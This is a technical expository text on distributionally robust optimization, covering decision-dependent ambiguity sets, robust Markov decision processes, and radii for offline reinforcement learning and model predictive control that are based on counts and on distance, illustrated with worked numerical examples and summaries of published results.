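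The argument treats one x at a time, so the radius can be any function of x, and

R(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · xⱼ · Q̄ᵢⱼ + θ(x) · Σᵢ xᵢ²

For example, suppose there are two items and Q̄ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5. The second item has the lower nominal coefficient but is untested, and s is its share. The nominal objective (1 − s)² + 0.5s² is lowest at s = 2/3. If the radius equals s, the robust value is lowest at s = 1/2. With a fixed radius of 0.5, it is lowest at s = 0.6.

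A closed form may still be nonconvex. In this example the nominal cost is convex, but the robust value curves downward when s is below 1/12. The general problem is hard even without robustness, because it includes the problem of finding the largest fully connected group in a network. For the radius that widens as the predicted cost falls, Bomze and colleagues prove that the problem stays convex if the constant γ is small enough and the nominal matrix is positive definite, which makes the nominal cost strictly convex. In other cases they use a solver for nonconvex problems.

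The formula also takes θ(x) as given. Bomze and colleagues prove statistical guarantees, but for radii that depend on the sample size and confidence level, not on x.

### Sets with a moving centre

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Ambiguity Set* (Noyan, Rudolf and Lejeune, 2018) studies ambiguity sets centred on a distribution that changes with the decision. It measures distance from that centre using earth mover's distances, which assign a penalty to moving probability from one outcome to another. If the penalty is the distance between the outcomes, the result is a Wasserstein distance. If every move has the same penalty, the result is the total variation distance. The paper identifies settings in which the problem remains tractable and includes applications in machine scheduling and humanitarian logistics.

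When the centre of the ambiguity set depends on the action x, the dual also contains products of functions of x and other variables. These are pᵢ(x) · vᵢ if the action changes the nominal probabilities, and λ times a distance that depends on x if the action moves the outcomes.

Price-dependent demand shows why the extra work can be worthwhile. Suppose a shop buys a product for €4, can sell it for €10 or €15, and gets nothing for unsold units. Demand is 100 units at €10 and 40 at €15. The shop has always charged €10, and it maximizes its worst-case profit. With a fixed set, it believes demand will be within some percentage of 100 at either price. If the set's centre moves with the price, the shop uses the correct forecast for each price, with a 10% margin.

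| Set | Chosen price | Order | Worst-case profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, within 10% of 100 | €15 | 90 | €990 | €240 |
| Fixed, within 60% of 100 | €15 | 40 | €440 | €440 |
| Moving centre, within 10% | €10 | 90 | €540 | €540 |

The narrow fixed set does not contain the true demand at €15, so its worst-case profit is wrong by €750. Widening the set to 60% makes the calculated worst case valid, but the shop still picks the wrong price, because with a fixed set of any width it has no reason to charge less than the maximum.

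A moving centre can also leave the ambiguity set empty. Suppose the listed outcomes are the demands recorded at €10, which all lie between 80 and 120, and the set at €15 requires a mean near 40. No distribution over those outcomes has such a mean, so the set is empty. The maximum over an empty set is minus infinity by convention, so an optimizer that does not check for this would treat the unfamiliar price as infinitely good. Rahimian and Mehrotra assume that the sets are never empty, and note that a solver can exclude actions that would make them empty. It is safer to list outcomes that only unfamiliar actions could produce as well.

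### A test of moving centres

Rahimian and Mehrotra measured the gain from a moving centre in two simulated problems. In the newsvendor problem, a shop chooses whole-number orders and prices for three products within a budget. In the facility-location problem, a company opens 5 of 10 possible sites to serve 20 customers. It earns 140 for each unit it delivers, less a transport cost equal to the distance, and pays 225 for each unit of unmet demand. Opening a site raises demand and makes it less variable.

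For each problem, Rahimian and Mehrotra compared two sets with the same tolerances around the mean and the second moment, which is the average of squared demand. The predicted mean and variance change with the decision in one set and stay at baseline values in the other, as if prices and sites had no effect on demand. For each setting, they generated 25 training samples of 100 demand scenarios, solved both problems on each sample, and evaluated the decisions on new data. In the newsvendor test, the new data were 30 samples of 500 scenarios.

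The decision-dependent set lowered costs on new data by up to 11% on average for the newsvendor problem and up to 7% for facility location. Post-decision disappointment, the cost on new data minus the cost calculated beforehand, was up to 65% lower in the newsvendor problem. The plots of these gains show the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the average gain, so the plotted values are higher than the estimated averages.

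Average disappointment stayed positive even with the decision-dependent set. Under the basic guarantee, it could not have been positive if the sets had always contained the true distribution, so some sets did not contain it. One likely reason is that every distribution in these sets assigns probability only to the 100 training scenarios, while new demand can take other values.

In the newsvendor problem, the gain came mainly from tracking the mean. It grew as prices affected mean demand more strongly, but barely changed with their effect on the variance. In facility location, tracking the variance also helped. The advantage shrank in some settings with highly variable demand, which Rahimian and Mehrotra attribute to both sets leading to similarly cautious decisions.

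The comparison favoured the moving centre because the optimizer had the exact formulas linking decisions to demand, including the strength of each effect, and the new data followed the same formulas. A decision-maker who has to estimate these effects would gain less, and might lose if the estimates were badly wrong. Rahimian and Mehrotra also made remote sites more attractive to customers, by a factor of up to three, because otherwise both sets would tend to lead to the same choice of sites.

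The fixed set was also centred too low for every permitted decision. In the facility problem, opening any site raises demand above the baseline. In the newsvendor problem, a product's demand responds at least six times as strongly to the price of each other product as to its own price, and in the opposite direction, so mean demand is above the baseline at every price the shop may charge. A fixed set centred on demand under a typical decision would have been harder to beat, and might have achieved part of the gain.

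The tolerances were fixed percentages that ignored familiarity, so none of this is evidence for novelty-dependent radii. A test of them would have to hide the demand formula, provide data from only some decisions, and compare a radius that grows with distance from those data with one that does not.

### The cost in computing time

Rahimian and Mehrotra solve the larger problems with a cutting-plane method that handles each demand scenario separately. The method first solves a master problem, which uses a low estimate of each scenario's contribution to the cost, to get a decision and multipliers. It then computes the true contributions and adds constraints wherever the estimates were too low. It stops when the lower bound from the master problem is close enough to the cost of the best decision found. In the newsvendor problem, the loss contains a product of the price and the number of unsold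 units, so a simple linear constraint computed at one price can be wrong at others. The method therefore combines several cases, each valid for part of the price range.

At medium and large sizes, the newsvendor problems took 2 to 25 times as long to solve with a decision-dependent ambiguity set as with a fixed one. The large problems, with three products and 5,000 scenarios, took up to 25 minutes on average. A commercial solver applied directly to the merged problem solved none of these large cases within an hour.

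For facility location, the decision-dependent problem reportedly took 2 to 12 times as long to solve as the fixed-set problem when both used the same cutting-plane method, but that method is slow for the fixed-set problem. With 20 sites, 40 customers and 500 scenarios, the decision-dependent problem took about two hours. The fixed-set problem took 13 minutes with the same method but only about 70 seconds with the commercial solver. With the fastest method for each problem, the decision-dependent one took roughly 90 to 280 times as long across the 20-site cases.

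## Radii from counts: one set for each state and action

The sets described so far apply to a single decision. A delivery robot makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects the situation it faces next. The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. When the decision-maker takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is below 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

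Offline reinforcement learning means finding a good policy using only a fixed record of past transitions. The simplest world model is a table of transition frequencies. If the record contains a state-action pair 100 times, and 30 of those transitions led to s′, the nominal probability of s′ is 0.3. A planner that treats these frequencies as exact is exposed to the optimizer's curse, because a pair with one or two lucky observations can look excellent. The number of times a pair appears in the record, N(s, a), also measures its novelty, so the planner can give a pair a wider ambiguity set when its count is low.

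### Robust value iteration

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the robust version of the MDP. Each state-action pair has its own ambiguity set 𝒫(s, a) of distributions over the next state. The decision-maker wants the policy with the highest expected total reward when every transition follows the worst distribution in its set. Since values are now rewards, the worst case is a minimum. Robust value iteration finds this policy as follows:

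1. Start with any guess V(s) for the value of each state, such as 0 everywhere.
2. For each pair, find the worst-case average value of the next state: σ(s, a) = min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′).
3. Replace V(s) with the largest value of r(s, a) + γ · σ(s, a) over all actions.
4. Return to step 2 unless the largest change in V is below a tolerance. For a policy within Δ of the best worst-case value, Iyengar uses (1 − γ) · Δ / (4γ).
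5. In each state, choose the action that gave the maximum in step 3.

Ordinary value iteration differs only in step 2, where it averages V under the nominal distribution.

The algorithm converges for any choice of sets. Suppose two guesses for V differ by at most 1 in every state. Under any one distribution, the average next values also differ by at most 1. Taking a minimum over distributions or a maximum over actions cannot increase the largest difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Each round therefore multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 10, the change per round should fall from 10 to one millionth in about 153 rounds. Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states and 10 actions took between 150 and 155 rounds, with or without robustness. The robust version took about twice as long to run as the non-robust version with 500 states, and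 nearly five times as long with 2,000.

Iyengar also tried the method on random stopping problems, in which the decision-maker either stops and collects a reward or pays to continue. With 95% confidence sets, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated model was correct, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies seemed to differ in only a few states. These figures come from the estimated model and its worst case, so they don't show how either policy would do under the true probabilities.

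### Why each pair has a separate set

Step 2 treats each state-action pair separately, which is possible only if the worst distribution at one pair does not restrict the choice at another. Researchers call sets with this property rectangular. With 10 states and 4 actions, each round consists of 40 small minimizations.

Linked sets can describe the evidence more accurately than separate ones. Suppose a route crosses two bridges, and inspection records show that at most one is in disrepair, but not which. Crossing a bridge in disrepair loses 10 units of reward, and taking a detour around both loses 15. Separate sets allow both bridges to be in disrepair at once, so the worst-case loss from crossing is 20 and the planner takes the detour. With a linked set, the worst-case loss is 10, so the planner crosses the bridges.

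The worst case at one bridge now depends on whether the policy also uses the other, so V(s) no longer summarizes everything that matters about the future, and step 2 fails. For general linked sets, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that finding the best robust policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. One natural linked set with this problem limits the model's average squared error over the whole dataset, which lets the worst case concentrate the error wherever it does the most damage. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) showed that, if the rewards can be anything, only sets that are separate for each state-action pair, or at least for each state, are tractable.

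Separate sets also let the worst distribution for a state-action pair change from one visit to the next, even though the true distribution may be fixed. Iyengar proved that this does not affect the worst-case value of a policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

Separating the sets does add caution, though. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which even the smallest separate sets that cover a linked set also admit distributions outside it. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared sets built from several value estimates on two small simulated problems. When data were scarce, sets that linked the estimates beat a box, which bounds each estimate separately, by up to 75%. Those sets contain value estimates, not transition probabilities, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

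### A radius from a count

Wang and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine separate sets with radii based on counts. Their main construction for covering the truth is a total variation set around the observed frequencies, with radius

ε(s, a) = min{ 1, √( S · log(SA/δ) / (8 · N(s, a)) ) }

Here δ is the permitted probability that at least one set misses its true distribution, the role that β played earlier. For S = 10, A = 4 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 1 for a pair with 8 or fewer observations, so its set contains every distribution. The radius is about 0.91 at 10 observations, 0.29 at 100 and 0.09 at 1,000, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many observations.

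The number of states matters because total variation distance is the largest error in the probability of any event. Ten next states can form 1,022 events, leaving out the impossible and the certain one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the chance that an event's observed frequency falls more than ε below its true probability to exp(−2nε²) after n observations. Applying the union bound to 1,022 events at each of 40 pairs gives a radius of 0.26 at 100 observations, slightly below Wang and Zou's 0.29. Their radius is therefore large enough at this size, but the constant in their formula may be too small for problems with few states.

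The same 40 sets give the basic guarantee for whichever policy the planner chooses. There are 4^10, or about a million, ways to assign one of four actions to each of ten states, but the union bound only has to allow for errors at the 40 state-action pairs.

This guarantee assumes that the record contains independent draws. Real logs record a sequence of states, so successive entries are dependent. Li and Kuhn (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use data from a single such sequence and prove that their worst-case estimate of a policy's long-run average reward is, in a precise statistical sense, the least conservative possible. Their set links the state-action pairs, so the simple algorithm above can't be used.

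### From a radius to a penalty

With a total variation set, step 2 of the algorithm has a simple solution. Moving probability ε(s, a) from the best next states to the worst state of all gives the worst distribution.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and an action has led to a state worth 10 in 90% of past cases and to a state worth 6 in the other 10%, so its nominal average next value is 9.6. Another of the ten states, a breakdown worth 0, has never followed this action. The penalty in the last column is γ times the difference between the nominal and worst-case averages.

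| Observations | Radius | Worst-case average next value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 8.18 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 6.71 | 2.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 8.69 | 0.82 |

As with a single decision, the penalty is at most the radius times the gap between the highest and lowest values, here discounted by γ. It therefore depends on what could go wrong as well as on how little the planner knows. If every next state is equally good, the penalty is zero, even for an action nobody has tried.

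Penalties accumulate over the course of a plan. Take a fixed policy, and let V₀ be its value under the nominal model and V its worst-case value. In each state, V₀ equals the reward plus γ times the nominal average of V₀ at the next state. V follows the same equation, except for a penalty b(s). Subtracting one equation from the other and repeating the substitution at each later state gives

V₀(s) − V(s) = E₀[ b(s₀) + γ · b(s₁) + γ² · b(s₂) + … ]

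where E₀ is the average over the paths that the nominal model predicts from s₀ = s. The total gap is the discounted sum of the penalties along the way. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 at every step adds up to 10, as much as a single penalty of 10 at the start. A long plan through familiar territory can thus have a lower worst-case value than a short plan with one unfamiliar step.

Small radii at each step can still give a very loose bound on the value of a long plan. Suppose a robot in the ten-state problem has repeated a task 1,000 times without a breakdown, earning a reward of 1 each time. A breakdown would end all future rewards. With γ = 0.99, the nominal value of continuing is 100. The set allows a breakdown probability of 0.091 at every step, so the worst-case value satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.909 × V, which gives about 10. With 100,000 observations, it rises only to about 52.

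This problem comes from extrapolation as well as sampling error. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a learned dynamics model can extrapolate where data are sparse, and that the resulting errors compound over longer simulated paths.

### Subtracting a penalty directly

Lower-confidence-bound methods, which are more common in offline reinforcement learning, subtract a penalty from the reward of rarely observed pairs instead of using an ambiguity set. The penalty is chosen to be at least as large as the likely error in the average next value, so that the planner underestimates the value of each policy.

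Wang and Zou show that their own update also adds the reward to the nominal next value and subtracts a penalty, but the ambiguity set determines that penalty. Unlike a directly chosen penalty, a set also lets the planner report the distribution behind each worst case, such as the 9.1% breakdown rate above, so an engineer can judge whether it is plausible. But the best lower-confidence-bound methods also adjust the penalty to how much the next state's value varies, and they need about as little data as Wang and Zou's best method.

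Wang and Zou compared the approaches on a random problem with 30 states and 20 actions, and on Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid that an agent must cross without falling into holes. They added 40 transitions at a time and averaged ten runs. Their robust method and a lower-confidence-bound method approached the best policy at similar rates. Planning on the nominal model alone was much slower and sometimes settled on a worse policy. These results support caution in general more than ambiguity sets in particular. The tests measured average return, so they don't show which method better avoids rare disasters.

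*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) gives every state-action pair a set of the same radius to guard against changes in the environment after data collection, and subtracts a separate penalty for scarce data. Separating the two makes sense because more data from the old environment reduces sampling error but doesn't stop the environment from changing.

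The approaches are closely related. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that several earlier methods are equivalent to robust MDPs, including one that assigns the lowest possible reward to every state-action pair missing from the data. Its own method avoids explicit conservatism, so not everyone in the field accepts that offline planning needs to plan for the worst case.

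### What the data must cover

Pairs missing from the data have a nominal reward of 0 in Wang and Zou's method, and their sets contain every distribution. The planner therefore avoids them where it can. This limits what any guarantee can promise, and the concentrability coefficient measures the limit. Choose a policy π\* for comparison. Let d(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that it spends at a pair, and let μ(s, a) be the pair's expected share of the data. Then

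C = max over all pairs of [ min{ d(s, a), 1/S } / μ(s, a) ]

Suppose the comparison policy spends 5% of its time braking hard on wet roads, but only 0.1% of the data comes from doing so. In a ten-state problem, C is then at least 50. If the data source never produces a pair that the policy uses, C is infinite and the theorems give no guarantee about how the planner compares with that policy. The cap of 1/S keeps C from being needlessly large when a policy spends most of its time in one state. If the data is spread evenly over all pairs, C is at most A.

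Wang and Zou's theorem for the total variation set says that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the chosen policy's true value falls short of the comparison policy's by at most

16 · S · C · log(NS/δ) / ((1 − γ)² · N) + √( 96 · S² · C · log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ · N) )

where N is the total number of transitions in the data. To keep the shortfall below Δ, the number of transitions has to be of order S² · C / ((1 − γ)⁴ · Δ²). The comparison policy can be any rule that picks one action per state. If the data do not cover the best policy, the result still applies to the best policy that they do cover. In the single-decision problem described earlier, the possible loss likewise depended on how well the data supported the best action.

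The theorem's constants are too large for it to guarantee much in practice. With S = 10, A = 4, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and C = 1, the bound stays above 10, the largest possible shortfall, until N reaches about 6.5 million transitions, and it doesn't fall to 1 until about 640 million. The theorem is more useful for showing how data needs grow with problem size than for predicting performance.

Wang and Zou's other theorem uses a chi-square set with radius

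ε(s, a) = 48 · log( 4SAN / ((1 − γ)δ) ) / N(s, a)

With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the shortfall is at most

√( K · S · C · log( 4SAN / ((1 − γ)δ) ) / ((1 − γ)³ · N) )

for some constant K whose size they do not give. The required number of transitions is now of order S · C / ((1 − γ)³ · Δ²), an improvement by a factor of S/(1 − γ), or 100 in the example if the constants were equal. No method can beat this rate when Δ is small. It also fits the standard result for ordinary MDPs with a simulator that supplies the same amount of data for every pair. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), order S · A / ((1 − γ)³ · Δ²) transitions are enough there, which is the same expression with A in place of C.

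The improved rate applies only once N exceeds a minimum of order 1 / ((1 − γ) · S · C · μ_min²), where μ_min is the smallest non-zero share μ(s, a) of the data. If the rarest recorded pair makes up a ten-thousandth of the data, the minimum in the example is of order 100 million. A rarely recorded pair can increase the data needed for the guarantee to apply to the whole problem, even if the comparison policy never uses that pair.

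### Good returns without covering the truth

The total variation set has to contain the entire true distribution, so its radius grows with S. The chi-square method needs less data because it only requires the worst-case value to be about as low as the true value, which is enough to find a policy with good returns. For a chi-square set, the penalty is at most γ times the square root of the radius times the standard deviation of the next state's value under the nominal distribution. This avoids the factor of S, but the set may not contain the true distribution.

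Wang and Zou describe the chi-square set as a subset of the total variation set, but their argument holds only for problems with about 190 or more states. Suppose the ten-state problem has 40,000 observations, 1,000 for each state-action pair, and one pair led to each of two next states half the time. The chi-square radius is about 1, so the chi-square set allows any split between the two states, even 100% to 0%. The total variation set allows each state only a probability between 41% and 59%. So for observed outcomes in a small problem, the chi-square set is the more cautious of the two.

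A chi-square set, however, excludes every outcome with a nominal probability of zero, so it rules out any next state that has never followed the pair. In the extreme case, where a pair has been observed only once, the nominal distribution puts all the probability on one next state. The set contains only that distribution, and the penalty is zero. With no observations, the set contains every distribution. One lucky trial can thus move an action from the largest possible penalty to none, which is the optimizer's curse again. The theorem's minimum on N avoids this by making it very likely that any pair in the data has many observations. A planner that uses the formula with a smaller N lacks this protection.

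### Rare disasters

Suppose the repetitive task really has a breakdown probability of 0.1% per step. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 observations contain no breakdown. If they contain none, the planner's conclusion depends heavily on the set:

- The chi-square set allows no breakdowns, so the worst-case value is 100 when γ = 0.99.
- The total variation set allows a breakdown probability of up to 9.1%, and the worst-case value is about 10.
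- The true value is about 91.

For average return, the chi-square answer is better, with an error of 9 instead of 81. The theorem on returns can hold even though the set excludes the true distribution, because an outcome with a tiny probability has little effect on a value that cannot exceed 100. But the true chance of a breakdown is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. If the breakdown is a fatal crash, a calculation that puts its probability at zero is useless, however good the policy's average return. The total variation set contains the true distribution, but its upper limit on the breakdown probability is about 90 times the true value, which might rule out the task.

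The data don't require either extreme. After 1,000 observations without a breakdown, a binomial bound puts the breakdown probability at no more than about 0.7%, even after allowing for errors at 40 pairs. The total variation radius is much larger because it covers errors anywhere in the distribution, including large errors in the frequencies of common outcomes.

A set based on likelihood comes closer to the binomial limit. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short early version of their work, measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(f‖p) = Σ f(s′) · log( f(s′)/p(s′) ), where f is the observed frequency and p the candidate probability. An outcome with f = 0 adds nothing to the sum, so p can be positive there. If all n observations led to the same next state, a radius of c/n allows all other states a combined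 probability of about c/n. With c taken from the large-sample rule that Iyengar uses and adjusted for 40 pairs, this limit is about 1.4% at n = 1,000. The limit is approximate and not guaranteed for small samples, but the set still allows a breakdown, and the limit falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The order of the two distributions matters. Iyengar's sets use D(p‖f), which is infinite if p allows an outcome that f does not, so they exclude unseen outcomes just as chi-square sets do. Nilim and El Ghaoui present both versions. A planner that must account for unseen disasters should use D(f‖p).

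Another remedy is to add imaginary observations to the counts, as a Bayesian prior does. Adding one imaginary breakdown to the 1,000 real observations raises the chi-square set's limit from zero to about 3.3%. But the answer then depends almost entirely on the imaginary breakdown, and Wang and Zou's theorem does not cover the modified set. Also, none of these sets can include a disaster that is not on the list of states.

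Rare outcomes can increase the amount of data needed even when they appear in the sample. For the fixed-radius Kullback–Leibler sets of Shi and Chi, the number of transitions needed grows in inverse proportion to the smallest positive transition probability that the best robust policy encounters. The bound in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) still contains a term of this kind. This is plausibly because the worst-case distribution in such a set can multiply the probability of a rare bad outcome many times over, so a small error in its estimated frequency has a large effect.

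### Sharing data between pairs

All these count-based radii treat state-action pairs as unrelated. If the table lists 50 km/h and 51 km/h as different actions, a thousand drives at 50 km/h do not shrink the set for 51 km/h. A finer table describes the situation better but leaves fewer observations in each cell, and with continuous speeds almost every count is 0 or 1.

Wang, Shi and Chi (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, describe each pair by d numerical features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Observing one pair therefore provides information about every pair with similar features. For a problem with H steps, the number of recorded sequences needed is of order C · d² · H⁴ / Δ², where C now measures coverage of the features. The number of states and actions no longer appears. Like Shi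 and Chi, they use a fixed radius for changes in the environment and a separate penalty for scarce data. The saving depends on the linear model being right, but a pair with familiar features can still behave differently for a reason the features leave out.

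## Radii from distance to the data

Counts fail when the action is a number on a continuous scale, such as a price or a steering angle. Suppose a shop has charged €10, €11 and €12, each on a thousand days. The count is zero for both €11.10 and €500. Rounding to the nearest euro doesn't solve the problem, because the shop would then treat €10.51 and €11.49 as the same action but €11.49 and €11.51 as unrelated.

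Distance-based radii replace counts with an assumption that nearby actions have similar outcome distributions. In the version that Qu, Jia and You use for their pricing sets, the Wasserstein distance W between the true distributions at two actions is at most a constant times the distance between the actions:

W( P\*(x), P\*(x′) ) ≤ c · ‖x − x′‖

If c is 2 and the outcome is the number of units sold per day, a €1 change in price moves the distribution of sales by at most 2 units. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) notes that such continuity assumptions are common in reinforcement learning theory.

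The same assumption often fails for total variation distance. This distance can equal its maximum of 1 no matter how small the change in the outcome is, as in the earlier stopping-distance example, so no constant c would work.

### The nearest-data radius

Let x be any available action, xᵢ the nearest action in the data, and d(x) the distance between them. The shop can use the sales recorded at xᵢ as its nominal distribution for x. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two distributions is never longer than a route through a third one, here the true distribution at xᵢ:

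W( P₀(x), P\*(x) ) ≤ W( P₀(x), P\*(xᵢ) ) + W( P\*(xᵢ), P\*(x) )

1. The first term on the right is the sampling error in the records at xᵢ. With high probability, it is at most some number s that depends on how many observations there are.
2. By the smoothness assumption, the other term is at most c · d(x).

A valid radius is therefore

ε(x) = c · d(x) + s

With c = 2 and s = 0.3, the radius is 0.5 for a price 10 cents from the nearest tried price and 6.3 for a price €3 away.

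This pointwise radius is derived from Qu, Jia and You's proof, but their theorem uses the single shared radius described earlier, which depends on the largest value of d(x). If the shop may charge anything from €10 to €15, the largest gap is the €3 between €12 and €15, so every price gets a shared radius of 6.3, whereas the pointwise radius at €10 is 0.3. Using pointwise radii does not weaken uniform coverage, because the only random errors are the sampling errors at the three tried prices, and a union bound over those three is enough.

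By the same reasoning, the records at each tried action give a valid set for x, so the shop can use the set with the smallest radius. A price 50 cents away with a sampling term of 3 gives a radius of 4, while a price €1 away with a sampling term of 0.3 gives a radius of 2.3.

Qu, Jia and You also allow the centre to blend the records from several tried actions. Suppose two tried prices are €2 apart, and the shop considers a price 50 cents from one and €1.50 from the other. If the blend puts a weight of ¾ on the nearer price and ¼ on the other, the weighted average distance to the data is 75 cents and the smoothness part of the bound is 1.5, compared with 1 for the nearer price alone. The blend may well be the better forecast in practice, but this can't be proved from the smoothness assumption alone.

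Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply the triangle inequality to robots whose true dynamics are deterministic. Their constant limits how fast the learned model's error can change, rather than how fast the outcome can. This helps if the model captures most of an action's effect, because the error then varies slowly. In their one-dimensional illustration, the constant is 0.19, no point is further than 0.36 from the training data, and the largest training error is 0.12, which gives an error bound of 0.19. They use one such bound throughout a trusted domain around the data and forbid the robot to plan outside that domain. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) lets the bound vary from point to point, so a planner can prefer regions where the error is low.

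### Why the sampling term shrinks slowly

For an outcome with k dimensions, Qu, Jia and You's sampling term at an action with n observations has the form

s = (a / n)^(1/k)

where a depends on the confidence level. Halving s takes 2^k times as many observations, which is 8 times as many for three dimensions, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. The formula applies to outcomes with at least three dimensions. For a single number, such as one day's sales, the error falls in proportion to 1/√n.

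The nominal distribution consists of n separate points, while the true distribution may be spread over a region. The Wasserstein distance between them is small only if most of the true probability lies close to a recorded point. Covering a line of length 1 with a grid of spacing 0.1 takes 10 points, but covering a cube with sides of length 1 takes 1,000, and covering its ten-dimensional equivalent takes 10 billion. Gaps between tried actions are just as hard to fill when the action has many dimensions.

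In their simulation, Qu, Jia and You set the radius by hand instead of calculating it. At the radius of 1.5 used in one test, their theorem guarantees only that the chosen prices earn at most 3 less than the best prices. Under their demand formula, the highest possible expected revenue is only about 2.3, so this guarantee gives no information about how good the chosen prices are. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, likewise finds that radii from such statistical bounds can be conservative.

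An ambiguity set could avoid the problem of dimension by limiting only the error in the expected cost, which is a single number. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) describes a decision-dependent set of this type, but notes that coverage at each fixed decision does not generally imply uniform coverage across decisions.

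### Average distance to past plans

Micheli, Summers and Lygeros (2022), in *Data-driven distributionally robust MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics*, derive a different radius for model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Here x is a plan, made up of the current state and a sequence of control inputs, and y is the resulting sequence of states. The true dynamics are linear:

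y = M · x + e

The matrix M is unknown, and e is random noise with an unknown distribution. The controller has an estimate M̂ and a record of N past plans x₁, …, x_N with their results y₁, …, y_N. To forecast a new plan, it takes each past result and adjusts it for the difference between the plans:

ŷᵢ(x) = yᵢ + M̂ · (x − xᵢ)

The nominal distribution P₀(x) assigns probability 1/N to each of these N forecasts. Let P̄(x) be the distribution that the same calculation would give with the true matrix M. Nobody can compute P̄(x), but introducing it splits the total error into two parts, and a separate lemma covers each part.

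**Model error.** Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − β/2, the matrix error ‖M̂ − M‖ is at most ε₁. This norm is the largest factor by which M̂ − M can lengthen any vector. Then, with the same probability,

W( P₀(x), P̄(x) ) ≤ ε₁ · (1/N) · Σ ‖x − xᵢ‖

To prove this, we move each forecast ŷᵢ(x) to its counterpart under the true matrix M. The past result yᵢ cancels, so the distance moved is the length of (M̂ − M) · (x − xᵢ), which is at most ε₁ · ‖x − xᵢ‖. Averaging these distances over the N forecasts gives the bound.

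**Sampling error.** With the true matrix, yᵢ − M · xᵢ is exactly the noise in trial i, so P̄(x) consists of N real noise samples added to M · x. Micheli and colleagues assume that very large noise values are rare enough, and apply a general theorem on sampling error by Fournier and Guillin. If y contains m numbers in total, with m > 2, then

Pr( W( P̄(x), P\*(x) ) ≥ κ ) ≤ C₁ · exp(−C₂ · N · κ^m) for κ ≤ 1

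For κ above 1, a smaller power that depends on the tails of the noise replaces m. Setting the right-hand side to β/2 and solving for κ gives

ε₂ = ( log(2C₁/β) / (C₂ · N) )^(1/m)

provided that N is large enough to make this at most 1. By the triangle inequality, a valid radius for the whole error is

ε(x) = ε₁ · (average distance from x to the past plans) + ε₂

This radius covers all plans at once, even though there are infinitely many, because the random errors do not depend on the plan. The matrix error is the same for every plan, so if it is below ε₁, the model-error bound holds for every x. The sampling error is also the same for every x, because the plan shifts both P̄(x) and P\*(x) by M · x, which leaves the distance between them unchanged. The union bound therefore only has to add two failure probabilities of β/2 each.

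The proof follows one by Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020). Their radius depends on something the decision-maker observes, such as the weather, rather than the decision. An optimizer can't choose the weather, so it can't seek out weather for which the model is too optimistic.

Micheli and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated system with two state variables. It had to keep the first variable close to 1 without exceeding it, and the second above zero. Using ten past trajectories, they tried 64 combinations of ε₁ and ε₂, with each radius between 10⁻⁷ and 1. Small radii led to many violations of the limits, and larger radii led to fewer violations but higher costs.

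They then compared the robust controller with one that had a radius of zero, using 10, 20, 30 or 40 trajectories and 50 random repetitions for each number. The robust controller violated the limits less often at only a slightly higher cost, and the difference shrank as data accumulated. To set the radii, Micheli and colleagues left out each trajectory in turn, predicted it from the others, and fitted ε₁ and ε₂ to the prediction errors. They did this instead of using the theorem, which they describe as conservative in practice. The fit estimates a typical error instead of an upper limit, so it lacks the theorem's guarantee. The comparison also had no controller with a fixed positive radius, so it supports caution but not specifically a radius that grows with distance.

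### Nearest or average distance

Suppose there are two past plans, at 0 and 2 on a line.

| New plan | Nearest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |

Average distance is convex in the plan because each distance ‖x − xᵢ‖ is convex and an average of convex functions is convex. Micheli and colleagues therefore get a convex problem that standard solvers can handle when the cost is the maximum of several linear functions. Nearest distance is not convex, since it is 0 at both past plans but 1 midway between them.

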